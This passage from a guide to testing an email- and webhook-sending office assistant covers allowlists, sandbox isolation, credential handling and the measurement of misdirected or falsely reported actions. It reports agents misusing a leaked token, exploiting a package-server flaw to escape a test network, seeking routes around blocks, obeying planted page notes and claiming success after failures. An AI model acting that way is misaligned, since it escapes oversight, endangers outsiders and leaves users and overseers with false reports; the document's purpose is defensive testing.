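The address starts with the same text as the permitted one, but domain names get more general from left to right, so this host belongs to whoever owns `billing.example`. Parsing the address, then comparing the complete host with the permitted one, avoids this mistake. METR's *Sandbox network isolation*, the documentation for an evaluation platform, describes network rules that follow the same principle and don't allow wildcards such as `*.example.com`.

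Allowing an exact host is still too broad if the tester shares that host with other people. A hosted request inspector, for example, may put every customer's receiver at the same host and distinguish them only by the rest of the address. The allowlist then needs the full address.

A permitted server can also reply with a redirect, which sends the caller to another address. Many programs follow redirects automatically, so a check made only before the first request doesn't cover the new address. The pseudocode turns off automatic redirects and checks each new address as if the agent had supplied it. The tester's own receiver has little need to redirect, and refusing every redirect is simpler if the live system doesn't need them.

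#### What the tool check misses

The check covers only the tools that contain it. If the assistant can also open a browser or run commands, it can send the summary another way, for example from a new webmail account.

A limit on the number of messages contains the damage from a wrong entry in the allowlist. Nylas suggests starting with 50 emails an hour. It also accepts a unique key with each request, and repeating a request with the same key within an hour doesn't send the email again. However, the sample code creates a new key every time the function runs, so an assistant that calls it twice sends two emails. This is useful in a test, because the tester wants to find out whether the assistant repeats itself.

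### Credentials that work only for test accounts

An agent that can log in only to test accounts can't change anything in a live one. The tester can set up a separate company in the accounting software, with its own secret value for webhook calls, and give the agent only that secret. If the agent then finds the real accounting system's address in an old email and calls it, that system will reject the call, provided it requires a secret.

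The tester should create these credentials for the test rather than lend the assistant their own. Security Affairs' *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* recommends tokens that expire quickly, permit only a few actions and are easy to revoke. Nylas points out that the tester can also close a separate mail account without affecting anyone else.

Keeping the credentials hidden from the agent is safer still. The code behind `post_webhook` can add the secret after the model has made its request, so the secret doesn't appear in the transcript and the agent can't use it elsewhere. METR's evaluation platform similarly protects the keys for the model itself by making all calls to the model from a trusted program outside the agent's environment. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide for its developers, describes a set-up that stores login tokens on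 the host computer, so the sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) contains no token for an agent to take.

Credentials do much less to control where an agent sends email. A sender doesn't need a secret to deliver mail to the client's server, so an account that can write to the test mailbox can normally write to the client too. The tester needs a mail service that restricts which addresses the account can send to.

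An agent may also find or create credentials that the tester never gave it. OpenAI reports that in AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside network services. Only a restriction on where the agent could connect would have stopped it from using these credentials.

### Outbound network control

An outbound network control should block everything by default and permit only what the test needs. For the assistant, that is the model's service, the test mail server and the webhook receiver.

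A ready-made list of permitted domains usually allows too much for this purpose. The University of Cambridge suggests that developers start with a profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else, then add the other domains each project needs. This is sensible for writing software, but an agent can publish to many of these services as well as download from them, and a network rule that permits a host generally permits both. If an agent needs certain packages, the tester can install them beforehand and keep the public registry blocked.

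#### Where the tool actually runs

A network rule restricts only the machine or container it is set on, and a tool may run somewhere else. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations, tool calls run in the main evaluation program, and only tools that need isolation, such as those for shell commands, send their work to a sandbox, according to the institute's *Sandboxing*. If `send_email` runs in the main program, a strict rule on the sandbox won't affect it. The tester has to find out where each tool runs and restrict that machine as well.

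The rule may also miss a mail server on the same computer. katosh's *Network filter*, the documentation for a tool that isolates agents on shared research computers, explains that the local mail server often accepts messages from any user without a login and sends them under that user's name. An agent with a command line could therefore email a stranger without opening an outside connection itself. To prevent this, the filter has to cover the local mail ports too, or the tester has to switch off the mail server.

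#### Limiting recipients at the mail server

A network rule that permits Gmail can't limit who receives the mail. A better arrangement lets the agent connect only to a mail server that the tester runs, and that server delivers only to `client-test.example`. For email, this combination is the strongest of the controls described here, because it works however the agent produced the message.

A commercial mail service can enforce some of the rules. Nylas can block an outgoing email before it leaves the platform, even if the forbidden recipient appears only in the BCC field or the SMTP envelope. It also records every decision, so the tester can look up why a message failed. But the example in its guide blocks one named domain and permits the rest, and nobody can list every stranger an agent might write to, so the tester still needs the allowlist in the tool's code. Outgoing rules also apply to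 the whole application. If the live assistant uses the same application, a rule that blocks the real client during the test could also stop real invoices to that client.

#### When the barrier itself has a flaw

A strong enough agent may break through a network control. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but it had a server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach a machine that was online, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* concludes that testers should count every permitted helper service as part of the barrier. OpenAI's tests were hacking exercises run with reduced safeguards. An assistant with two office tools is very unlikely to break out this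 way, and a wrong setting is the more realistic danger.

The same mistake can also affect every layer. If the tester copies one scope list into the prompt, the tool, the mail server and the network rule, and that list accidentally includes the real client's domain, all four will allow the email. Another person should read the list before anyone copies it.

### Refusing or capturing a misdirected action

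When the assistant tries to email the real client, the tester can keep the message from reaching the client by refusing it or capturing it. If the tester refuses it, the tool returns an error. If the tester captures it, the message goes to the tester's receiver and the tool reports success.

| | Refusing | Capturing |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets back | An error | The usual confirmation |
| What the tester learns | Whom the agent tried to reach, and how it reacts to a barrier | What the agent would have sent, and what it does afterwards |
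| How it can go wrong | The agent looks for another way to reach the client | A wrong setting delivers the message to the client |

Blocking an action can lead an agent to take another misdirected one. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the target is offline or the task is impossible. After a blocked email, the agent might try the client's other address, then a colleague's. Errors at the network level may not include the reason for the block. In the system that AI Agent Assembly documents, a blocked tool receives only a refused connection, which an agent could easily mistake for a technical fault and try to work around. An error that reads "This recipient is outside the permitted list. Do not try another route" makes that less likely.

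Capturing a message avoids the provocation of refusing it and gives the tester more to examine. If the assistant sends a summary to the wrong client, the tester can read the whole message and see whether the assistant later notices its error. If the send is refused, the tester may only have the draft, and the assistant never gets the chance to correct itself.

Email is simple to capture. The tester's mail server changes the envelope recipient to the test inbox and leaves the visible To line unchanged, so the message still shows where the agent tried to send it. A capture server such as Mailpit doesn't need to change the recipient.

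Webhooks are harder because the agent expects a useful reply. The receiver has to make up the reply a stranger's system would have given, so the call becomes a simulation. Encryption also makes it hard to redirect a call at the network level. The tester's server can't prove that it is the stranger's domain the call was meant for, so the connection normally fails. Changing the destination in the tool's own code is easier.

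Capturing also leaves the agent with the false belief that the client has the summary, so it may tell its user so or wait for a reply that can't come. The tester has to remember this when judging whether the agent reported truthfully, because the test supplied the confirmation.

For the office assistant, it makes sense to capture misdirected emails and refuse misdirected webhook calls. The network should block all other outbound traffic, so that an email that isn't captured causes an error instead of reaching the client. If the live assistant will have an allowlist that refuses actions on other targets, the tester should also do some runs with refusals to see how the assistant responds.

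A third option, for serious cases, is to end the run. Anthropic has built an automatic classifier for its internal security evaluations to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to break out of the test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent cannot try another route.

### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. Anthropic says it follows them too. The practices don't apply to customers who use its ordinary models, so nobody testing an office assistant has to adopt them, but most are easy to apply to those tests.

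- **No internet access by default.** The test environment may connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.
- **Verification before each evaluation.** Evaluators confirm that the network is closed. They also have the model examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
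- **Solvable tasks.** Evaluators check that the agent can complete the task as intended.
- **Boundaries as instructions.** Every prompt names the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the run leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends it.

A test with real deliveries needs only a narrow exception to the first rule. The assistant can reach only two receivers, and the tester owns both.

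The tester can check that the assistant's task is solvable by doing it by hand from the assistant's account. If the summary reaches the test mailbox and the webhook call reaches the receiver, the assistant can succeed without leaving the scope.

Some of the practices have more evidence behind them than others. Live monitoring would have helped in AISI's test, which had none. The case for solvable tasks is weaker, because unsolvable tasks don't fully explain why agents broke the limits. Some of AISI's agents did so even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI has still decided on much the same measures, including extra checks that its tasks are solvable, and now requires a reason for any internet access.

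Regular checks are worthwhile even for experienced teams. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various wrong settings that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

An office assistant is much easier to monitor than an agent in a hacking test, where even permitted actions look suspicious. The assistant may contact only one mail domain and one webhook host, so a simple rule can end the run the first time the assistant tries to reach anything else, or the second time if the tester wants to see how it responds to a refusal.

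### Before the first live action

The surest way to check the barriers is to try to get past them. This requires a forbidden target, which the tester should also own so that a failed barrier harms nobody. A second domain with its own mailbox and webhook receiver, here called `off-limits.example`, works well. Aident similarly recommends test addresses that the team controls, one on the public internet and one on a private network.

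The forbidden domain must not appear in any list of blocked targets. If it does, a refusal shows only that the tester blocked that one name, and the assistant may still be able to reach anyone else on the internet. The forbidden receivers also have to work. Otherwise, an empty inbox may mean that the mailbox was broken rather than that the barrier worked.

1. Have a second person compare the allowlist with the written scope, line by line.
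2. Search the assistant's contacts, old threads, files and settings for real addresses, and replace them.
3. List the names of all credentials the agent can reach, without printing their values, and remove any that work on a live system.
4. Send one email and one webhook call by hand to the permitted targets, from the assistant's own accounts, and confirm that both arrive.
5. Send one email and one webhook call to the forbidden targets from a computer outside the test, and confirm that both arrive there too.
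6. Now try to reach the forbidden targets through the assistant's own tools. Put the forbidden mailbox in the To field, then in a hidden copy, then in a contact group. Call the forbidden webhook directly, then through a redirect from the permitted receiver.
7. If the agent has a browser or a command line, repeat the attempt from there with the tool check out of the way, including through any mail server on the same machine.
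8. Confirm that nothing new arrived at the forbidden targets and that the log shows every attempt. Keep the log where the agent can't change it.
9. Exceed the message limit on purpose, using the permitted mailbox, and check that the extra email fails.
10. Trigger the monitor with a forbidden address and check that the run ends. Have the person responsible for stopping the test practise cutting off network access.
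11. Repeat steps 4 to 8 before each new batch of runs and after any change to the tools, accounts or network.

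## How is the agent's behaviour measured at the receiver?

Once the barriers are working, the tester can run the office assistant and compare its reports with what reached the mailbox and the webhook receiver. If they differ, the tester should normally rely on the receivers' records, because a tool's "success" usually means only that the next server accepted the message.

### How often agents wrongly report success

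*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer that the job was done. This happened in 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. That check may explain the difference, but one group of tasks is not enough to establish it.

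Agents report failures much more reliably when the tool returns an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models stated a made-up value in at most 1.2% of cases when the tool returned an error, but in up to 45.3% when it reported success and left out the result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a smaller gap in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so in some of the 58.8% they would probably have reported a problem anyway. If a later server drops an email, the agent gets no sign of failure.

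An agent may claim success even when it can see that its tool call failed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a tool call that had visibly failed, and 22.8% of the responses still claimed success. In the first three models they tested, these claims came mostly from prompts that forced a choice or asked the model to hide the failure, and neutral prompts produced almost none. When the instructions required separate entries for status, evidence, limitation and next action, the rate across all six models fell to 0.8%.

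Having another AI model read the transcripts is a weak substitute for checking the receiver. Advani asked five models to tell false claims of success from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as true. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better, but checking the mailbox shows directly whether the message arrived.

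### One run from start to finish

A test token is a unique string, such as `R4817`, that lets the tester match what arrives at the receiver to the run that produced it.

1. Reset the receivers. The tester archives all earlier messages and restores the assistant's contacts, files and sent folder to their starting state. A message sent by hand confirms that the mailbox works, and the tester then removes it.
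2. Issue the token. A script puts `R4817` in the invoice number, in the client's address (`accounts-r4817@client-test.example`) and in the path of the webhook address. If the assistant leaves out the invoice number, the address still identifies the run. If it uses the wrong address, the invoice number does.
3. Run the task. The assistant gets its usual request and works until it writes its final message or reaches a time limit. The tester saves the transcript, the tools' logs and the list of refused attempts.
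4. Wait a fixed time, for example five minutes. The tester chooses the period beforehand from trial deliveries and uses it for every run.
5. Collect what arrived. This includes each email's envelope recipients, attachments and arrival time, and the full content of each webhook request.
6. Compare. A program checks the recipient, month, total and number of copies against the request. The tester then compares the result with the assistant's final message.
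7. Clean up. The tester stores the evidence, removes the test data from the assistant's account and withdraws the run's credentials. The address stays open, so that a late message still arrives and the tester can add it to the right run.

An empty mailbox during the wait doesn't yet mean failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends that such checks return true, false or unknown, because a change can take time to become visible. The check must only read data, so that repeating it changes nothing. In the office test, "unknown" becomes "not received" after the five-minute wait.

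The comparison may give different results for the two tools. Suppose the assistant writes, "I've emailed the summary and notified accounting." The mailbox holds one email with the right total, but the webhook log shows two identical requests 31 seconds apart. The tester should score the email as correct and, separately, the webhook call as a duplicate.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What the tester finds |
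|---|---|
| Correct single delivery | One copy with the right content at the right target |
| Claimed but not received | Nothing arrived in time, but the agent reported success |
| Duplicate | More than one copy at the right target |
| Misdirected action | An attempt to reach a target outside the scope |
| No attempt | No tool call to send the message, and no claim that the agent sent it |

A delivery with last month's figures fits none of these categories, and neither does a failed attempt that the agent reports honestly. A real test needs a label for each, and a rule for runs that fit two categories. The safest rule is to give misdirected actions priority, since only they can reach a third party.

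"Claimed but not received" covers several faults. The email may have disappeared on the way, or the tool may have returned an error that the agent ignored, which *HINTBench* (2026) calls a "state false report". The agent may also never have called the tool. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes such cases from a joint exercise by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes. It also reports a welcome email that mentioned an attached handbook but had no attachment. In addition, agents sent at least eight emails to addresses they had guessed for a colleague whose real address was in the database.

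### Retries and late arrivals

If an email takes six minutes and the tester waits five, the run wrongly counts as "claimed but not received". Without a token, the late email also looks like a duplicate in the next run. The tester should report how many messages arrived late, and lengthen the wait for all runs if there are more than a few.

A duplicate email may not be the agent's doing. If the transcript shows two tool calls, the agent sent the message twice. If it shows one tool call but the application made two requests, the application's software retried automatically. If the application sent one email and two copies arrived, the mail servers repeated it. All three count as duplicates because the client gets two emails, but each needs a different fix.

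In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built six simulated services, including email and billing, to measure how such repeats arise. Li caused faults at the point where each service receives a request, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. When software retried failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

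Whether the agents' own retries created duplicates depended on the fault. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Waiting helped little, since all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request created a duplicate, nearly always because they had checked an out-of-date list. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

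A tester who owns the webhook receiver can reproduce this fault by setting the receiver to record the request but withhold its reply. If the assistant calls again, the tester can check the log to see whether the second request reused the first one's unique key (an idempotency key), which would prevent a duplicate. When Li's services accepted these keys for every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

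The wording of the task also affects how often an agent duplicates an action. Li's instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that a check could have resolved. The tester should therefore include such a reminder only if real users will.

Counting only duplicates would favour an agent that never retries. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that after a timeout, the first attempt may have failed, may still be running or may have succeeded without the agent seeing it. A retry is safe only if the agent has proof that the first attempt failed for good, or a key that prevents a second effect. In their experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna created no duplicates with either of two prompt wordings. But it completed the task safely in 39 of 40 cases with one wording and in only 22 of 40 with the other, where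 it usually failed because it stopped or waited.

### An example with 200 runs

Suppose the tester runs the email task 200 times and gets these invented results. The tester's barriers blocked all five misdirected emails.

| Outcome | Runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct single delivery | 176 | 88.0% | 82.8% to 91.8% |
| Claimed but not received | 9 | 4.5% | 2.4% to 8.3% |
| Duplicate | 6 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
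| Misdirected and blocked | 5 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| No attempt | 4 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |

The last column shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the observed share. It uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts than the familiar "plus or minus" margin. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

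```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
```

For the misdirected emails, *p* is 5/200 = 0.025. The centre is then 3.4% and the margin 2.3 percentage points, which gives an interval of 1.1% to 5.7%. Based on this test, an assistant that handles a thousand invoices a year might aim at the wrong target anywhere from 11 to 57 times.

If the assistant reported success in the 176 correct runs, the six with duplicates and the nine where nothing arrived, the user saw 191 reports of success. Nine of those reports, or about one in 21, were false.

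The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but 20 runs with the same awkward invoice tend to fail together. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents doing computer-aided design, the agents failed silently in 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%). The Wilson interval was 9.5% to 20.4%, but allowing for repeated tasks widened it to 5.8% to 24.4%.

Li corrects for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one task are, with 0 meaning no more alike than runs of different tasks. If the 200 runs used ten invoices 20 times each and *ρ* was 0.1, they would give only as much information as about 69 independent runs. The interval for misdirected emails would then be 0.6% to 9.4%. Using 200 different invoices takes little extra effort and avoids most of the problem.

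### Failures too rare to see

Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations comes from hacking exercises, so it doesn't predict how an office assistant will behave. It does show how large a test has to be to find incidents that rare.

If an incident occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all stay clean is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The tester therefore has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing even one incident.

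To find out how many clean runs would rule out a higher rate, the tester asks when such a long clean series would become surprising. With 95% confidence, that is when its probability falls to 5%:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

It takes about 30,000 runs without an incident to bring the highest plausible incident rate down to 1 in 10,000. Estimating that rate as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs without an incident, gives nearly the same answer.

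| Runs, all clean | Highest rate still plausible (95%) | Chance of at least one incident if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

With a five-minute wait after each run, 30,000 runs would take 104 days one after another. Running fifty at a time, each with its own token and address, would take about two days. If one run goes wrong, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same bound.

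*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a case where the true success rate was known. A scheduler choosing at random should have solved one kind of task once in 70 tries (1.43%), but it solved none in 256, which had only about a 2.5% chance of happening. Resampling the observed results, a common way to calculate uncertainty, gave an uncertainty of zero because every result was the same. The Wilson interval reached up to 1.48%, so it just included the true rate.

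These calculations concern a failure the tester already knows to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely the next run is to fail in a way not yet seen. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. Suppose three of the five misdirected emails went to the accountant in an old thread, one to an invented address and one to a mailing list. Two types have occurred once, so the chance that the next run reveals a new type of misdirected email is about 2/200, or 1%.

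If a tester recalculates after every run and stops as soon as the figure looks good, an ordinary 95% bound will be too optimistic, because every look is another chance to stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues' method gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester looks. In its basic form, it requires test tasks drawn at random from the kind of work the agent will do in use, so a handful of tidy sample invoices would not be enough.

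### Measuring from the page's side

The same approach works for agents that use a browser. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a script in each test page that records clicks, submitted text and permission requests, and sends them to the researchers' server. This let them score six open-source agent programs and two commercial ones in the same way, although the programs keep different logs and the commercial ones don't reveal their internal steps.

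In each of their 505 tasks, the researchers tried to get the agent to do something unsafe, such as entering card details that the user's request didn't call for. An agent that does nothing unsafe may have resisted the attack, or it may have been unable to use the page. So they paired each task with a harmless one that needed the same clicks or typing, and counted the agent as having resisted only if it could do the harmless version.

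The program Skyvern 2.0 could handle 85% of the tasks but resisted only 58% of the attacks on them, while Agent-E could handle 61% and resisted 80%. Without the paired tasks, Agent-E's failures to operate a page would have counted as caution. For the office assistant's four runs with no attempt, the tester can run a similar check by asking it to send a one-line email to the same mailbox. If it can't, the problem is its abilities or the setup.

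A page script can record that the agent clicked "Send", but the server may still reject the request. The click is only evidence of an attempt, so the tester needs to check the receiver, such as a mailbox, to find out whether the message arrived.

### Attempts and effects

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) shows that what an agent attempts can differ greatly from what takes effect. A browser agent worked in its user's signed-in account. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a two-sentence note on the page said the work was blocked until somebody cleared an access review. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup, and the page supplied a webhook address that would receive the account's billing data. Without protection, the agent approved the access or registered the address in all 73 runs.

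Hossen then added a check at the endpoint, the part of the service that receives the request. Before each run, the service got a list of what the user's task authorised, and it rejected everything else. The agent still sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs with the check, 103 times in total, and the service rejected every one. The check also allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it.

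If Hossen had counted only effects, the agent would have seemed to go from failing every time to never failing, but the count of attempts shows that its behaviour hadn't improved at all. Effects are still worth counting because they show whether the whole system protects outsiders, while attempts show what would happen if somebody removed the check or the agent moved to a service without one. The tests ran on Hossen's own server, with two models and one planted note per scenario, so the 100% is not an estimate of how often agents obey such notes elsewhere.

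The office example has the same gap. In 200 runs, the assistant tried to send five emails to the wrong target, but none arrived. A report needs both numbers to show that the assistant made mistakes and that the barriers stopped them. Emails refused by a barrier never reach the receiver, so the tester has to get the attempts from the barrier's log. The tester should count both runs and individual attempts, since one run may contain several attempts.

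The agent's report can cause harm even when the service rejects its action. In the access scenario with the check, the agent wrongly stated in two of 53 final answers that the access was approved, and in 49 it told the user to approve it. A user who followed that advice would have approved the access by hand just after the service had stopped the agent from doing so.

Hossen also tested a case in which the task named one account and the page asked for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of its eight. An office tester can copy this test using two mailboxes they own for clients with similar names, with only one mailbox in scope for the run.

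### Scoring correctness and safety separately

The Singapore and Korean institutes scored each run separately for correctness and safety. For an agent scheduling a meeting with another company, the correctness score depended on whether the invitation had the right time and whether everybody received a summary. The safety score depended on whether the other company also received an internal note about possibly suing it. With a single combined score, a correctly timed invitation could have offset the leaked note.

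Each institute ran 12 tasks ten times with each of three models, in its own test environment. In Singapore's runs of one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. Two of the models met all the correctness criteria in every run of this task, but none of their runs was fully safe. Across the tests, between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment.

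Some of that spread came from the test itself. On Singapore's six tasks, the same model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35% of runs in Korea's. A tester should therefore compare two versions of an assistant only on the same setup.

If the agent never sent the email that a safety criterion was about, the institutes marked the criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. They reported how often this happened, because an agent that fails early can otherwise look safe. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an extreme case from an earlier round. In Korea's environment, 82% of the safety criteria did not apply to one model's runs, and the model met 60% of the rest but only 7% of the correctness criteria. By the same rule, the office assistant's four runs without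 an attempt are left out, and its rate of misdirected emails becomes 5 in 196.

An AI model scored the runs from the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and people checked a tenth of them. In the earlier round, the human checkers disagreed with the model on 6% to 7% of the correctness scores and 18% of the safety scores. One common error was to count an agent's reading of confidential data as a leak, even when the agent had passed nothing on.

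The tester can settle many of these cases by checking the received email. If the tester puts a second token in a confidential file, a program can search for that token in everything that arrives. The search finds copied text but misses paraphrases, so someone still has to read a sample of the emails.

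## How does this compare with simulated tools, copied sites and blocked requests?

A tester who doesn't want an agent's messages to reach anyone can simulate the tool, copy the website, use a provider's test mode, or let the agent work on a live site and block its last request. Each method stops the action somewhere between the tool call and the recipient, so the tester learns nothing about what would happen after that point.

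### Simulated tools

A simulated tool stops an agent's action earliest. A simulated `send_email` returns "sent" without contacting a mail server, so a test can run thousands of times without bothering anyone.

In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023), a language model simulates the tools. It reads each call from the agent and makes up a plausible reply, so nobody had to program the benchmark's 311 tools. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) uses simulated tools to measure whether agents carry out harmful requests. Simulation suits such tests because the harmful requests must not take real effect anywhere.

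Government testing bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere reused tasks from both benchmarks in a joint exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. All the tools were synthetic, which made the test less realistic but avoided unforeseen effects on the real world (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). A language model had simulated some of the original tools, and its replies could vary from run to run. The testers replaced these tools with fixed versions written by hand so that they could compare agents across nine languages.

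Some of their 158 tasks would also suit the office assistant. In one kind, the user asks the agent to send information to someone whose name several contacts share. With simulated tools, a tester can write dozens of such cases without creating any mailboxes.

The stand-in has to behave like the real service, which is harder than it looks. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. They recorded requests and replies from real accounts and checked that the stand-ins returned the same fields and changed the same data. They found 11 recurring kinds of bug in the stand-ins and 65 peculiarities of the real services.

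A tester who writes a quick stand-in for the accounting system probably won't go to this trouble. If the stand-in accepts a date format that the real system rejects, the assistant can pass every simulated run and still fail when it is first used on the real system.

ClawsBench compares the services' databases before and after each run, so an agent's claims don't affect its score. On safety tasks, a harmful action earns a negative score and doing nothing earns zero. With full instructions for the services, agents completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 33% of the safety runs. The models that completed the most tasks weren't consistently the safest or the least safe. The study included 7,224 runs, which would be slow with real deliveries.

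An entry in a simulated mailbox shows that the agent addressed the summary correctly, but not whether a real mail system would have returned it, added a blind copy or sent it twice.

Simulation also doesn't keep an agent inside the test, so the tester still has to block the network. Irregular's fictional company was a simulation too, but models attacked a real company because the internet connection was open.

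### Copied websites and local services

An agent that uses a browser needs pages to click on, so the tester has to copy a whole site. WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 812 tasks on five websites that the tester hosts. After a run, it checks the state of the site, the agent's answer or the last web address the agent visited.

Researchers still use WebArena because its sites don't change between runs. *WebXSkill* (2026) explains that a difference in scores is therefore more likely to come from the agent than from the website. *WebXSkill* also used live websites but had to exclude some by hand because of robot checks or tasks that no longer worked.

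Mistakes in a fixed copy also persist. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) kept only 581 single-site tasks from WebArena, partly because some instructions or reference answers were unusable.

Newer benchmarks copy many more services. *CUA-Gym* (2026) has 94 imitation web applications, including Gmail, Outlook, Slack and GitHub, none connected to the real service. *SentinelBench* (2026) includes a mailbox modelled on Gmail and Outlook, with 260 emails and new ones arriving during the run. The mailbox has a compose window, but *SentinelBench* doesn't list sending among the actions that work from start to finish. Testers who want to try out an agent that sends email should check that a copy supports sending before choosing it.

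Copied sites leave out much of the complexity of the live web, as *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out. But live sites change constantly, which makes it hard to check automatically whether the agent succeeded.

Instead of imitating a service, a tester can install a real program that does the same job. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this in its benchmark, Toolathlon. It replaces Gmail with the mail server Poste.io and the shop platform Shopify with WooCommerce, both running on the tester's own machines. A realistic Gmail inbox with hundreds of senders would have required hundreds of Google accounts for every user of the benchmark, and somebody would have had to reset the inbox before each run. On a local server, a script can create dozens of accounts and fill them with messages.

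Testing a webhook against a local installation can show more than sending it to a receiver that only records requests. If the tester can install the client's accounting software with an empty ledger, the assistant's call can create a real booking. The tester sees whether the software accepts the invoice and whether a repeated call books it twice.

### Test modes and dry runs

Some providers offer a test mode of their own service. Payment companies, for example, publish card numbers that work only in test mode, including one that always succeeds and another that always fails. The agent sends a real request to the provider's computers, but no money moves. Amazon's simulator addresses for email work similarly.

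A dry run, which returns the planned action without carrying it out, can reveal a wrong recipient or a missing field. It doesn't show what the agent does after a successful action unless the tester disguises the reply as a normal confirmation.

Test modes are cheap, and the provider maintains them. The provider also chooses what to omit, which may include fraud checks and limits on the number of messages. A test mode that moves no money may still send real emails, as Paddle's does.

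A tester should therefore treat the test mode as a live service until a trial shows otherwise. For the office assistant, the tester would enter only addresses they own in the accounting provider's test company. They would also use credentials that the live system rejects, because the test and live versions may differ only in a web address or a key.

### Blocked requests on live sites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), not to be confused with ClawsBench, lets an agent use a live website up to the last step. It includes 153 everyday tasks on 144 websites, such as ordering food, booking a trip or applying for a job.

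A person first completes each task in the same browser set-up and identifies the final request, such as one that would place an order or submit an application. The researchers record its web address, its type and the data it must contain. During the agent's run, a program watches everything the browser sends. When a request matches the recorded details, the program saves its content and stops it before it reaches the website's server. All other traffic goes through, so the agent has to deal with the real menus, error messages and robot checks.

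Blocking a request works only if that single request causes the irreversible change. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that involved a chain of irreversible steps, a real payment they couldn't safely stop, or a compulsory phone or identity check. When people did the remaining tasks, the program blocked every marked request and never blocked ordinary navigation.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then grades the agent's run as a pass or fail by comparing it with the person's. The agent can take a different path, but it must reach the final request with the right data or stop at a point the rules allow, such as a phone check.

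| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% |
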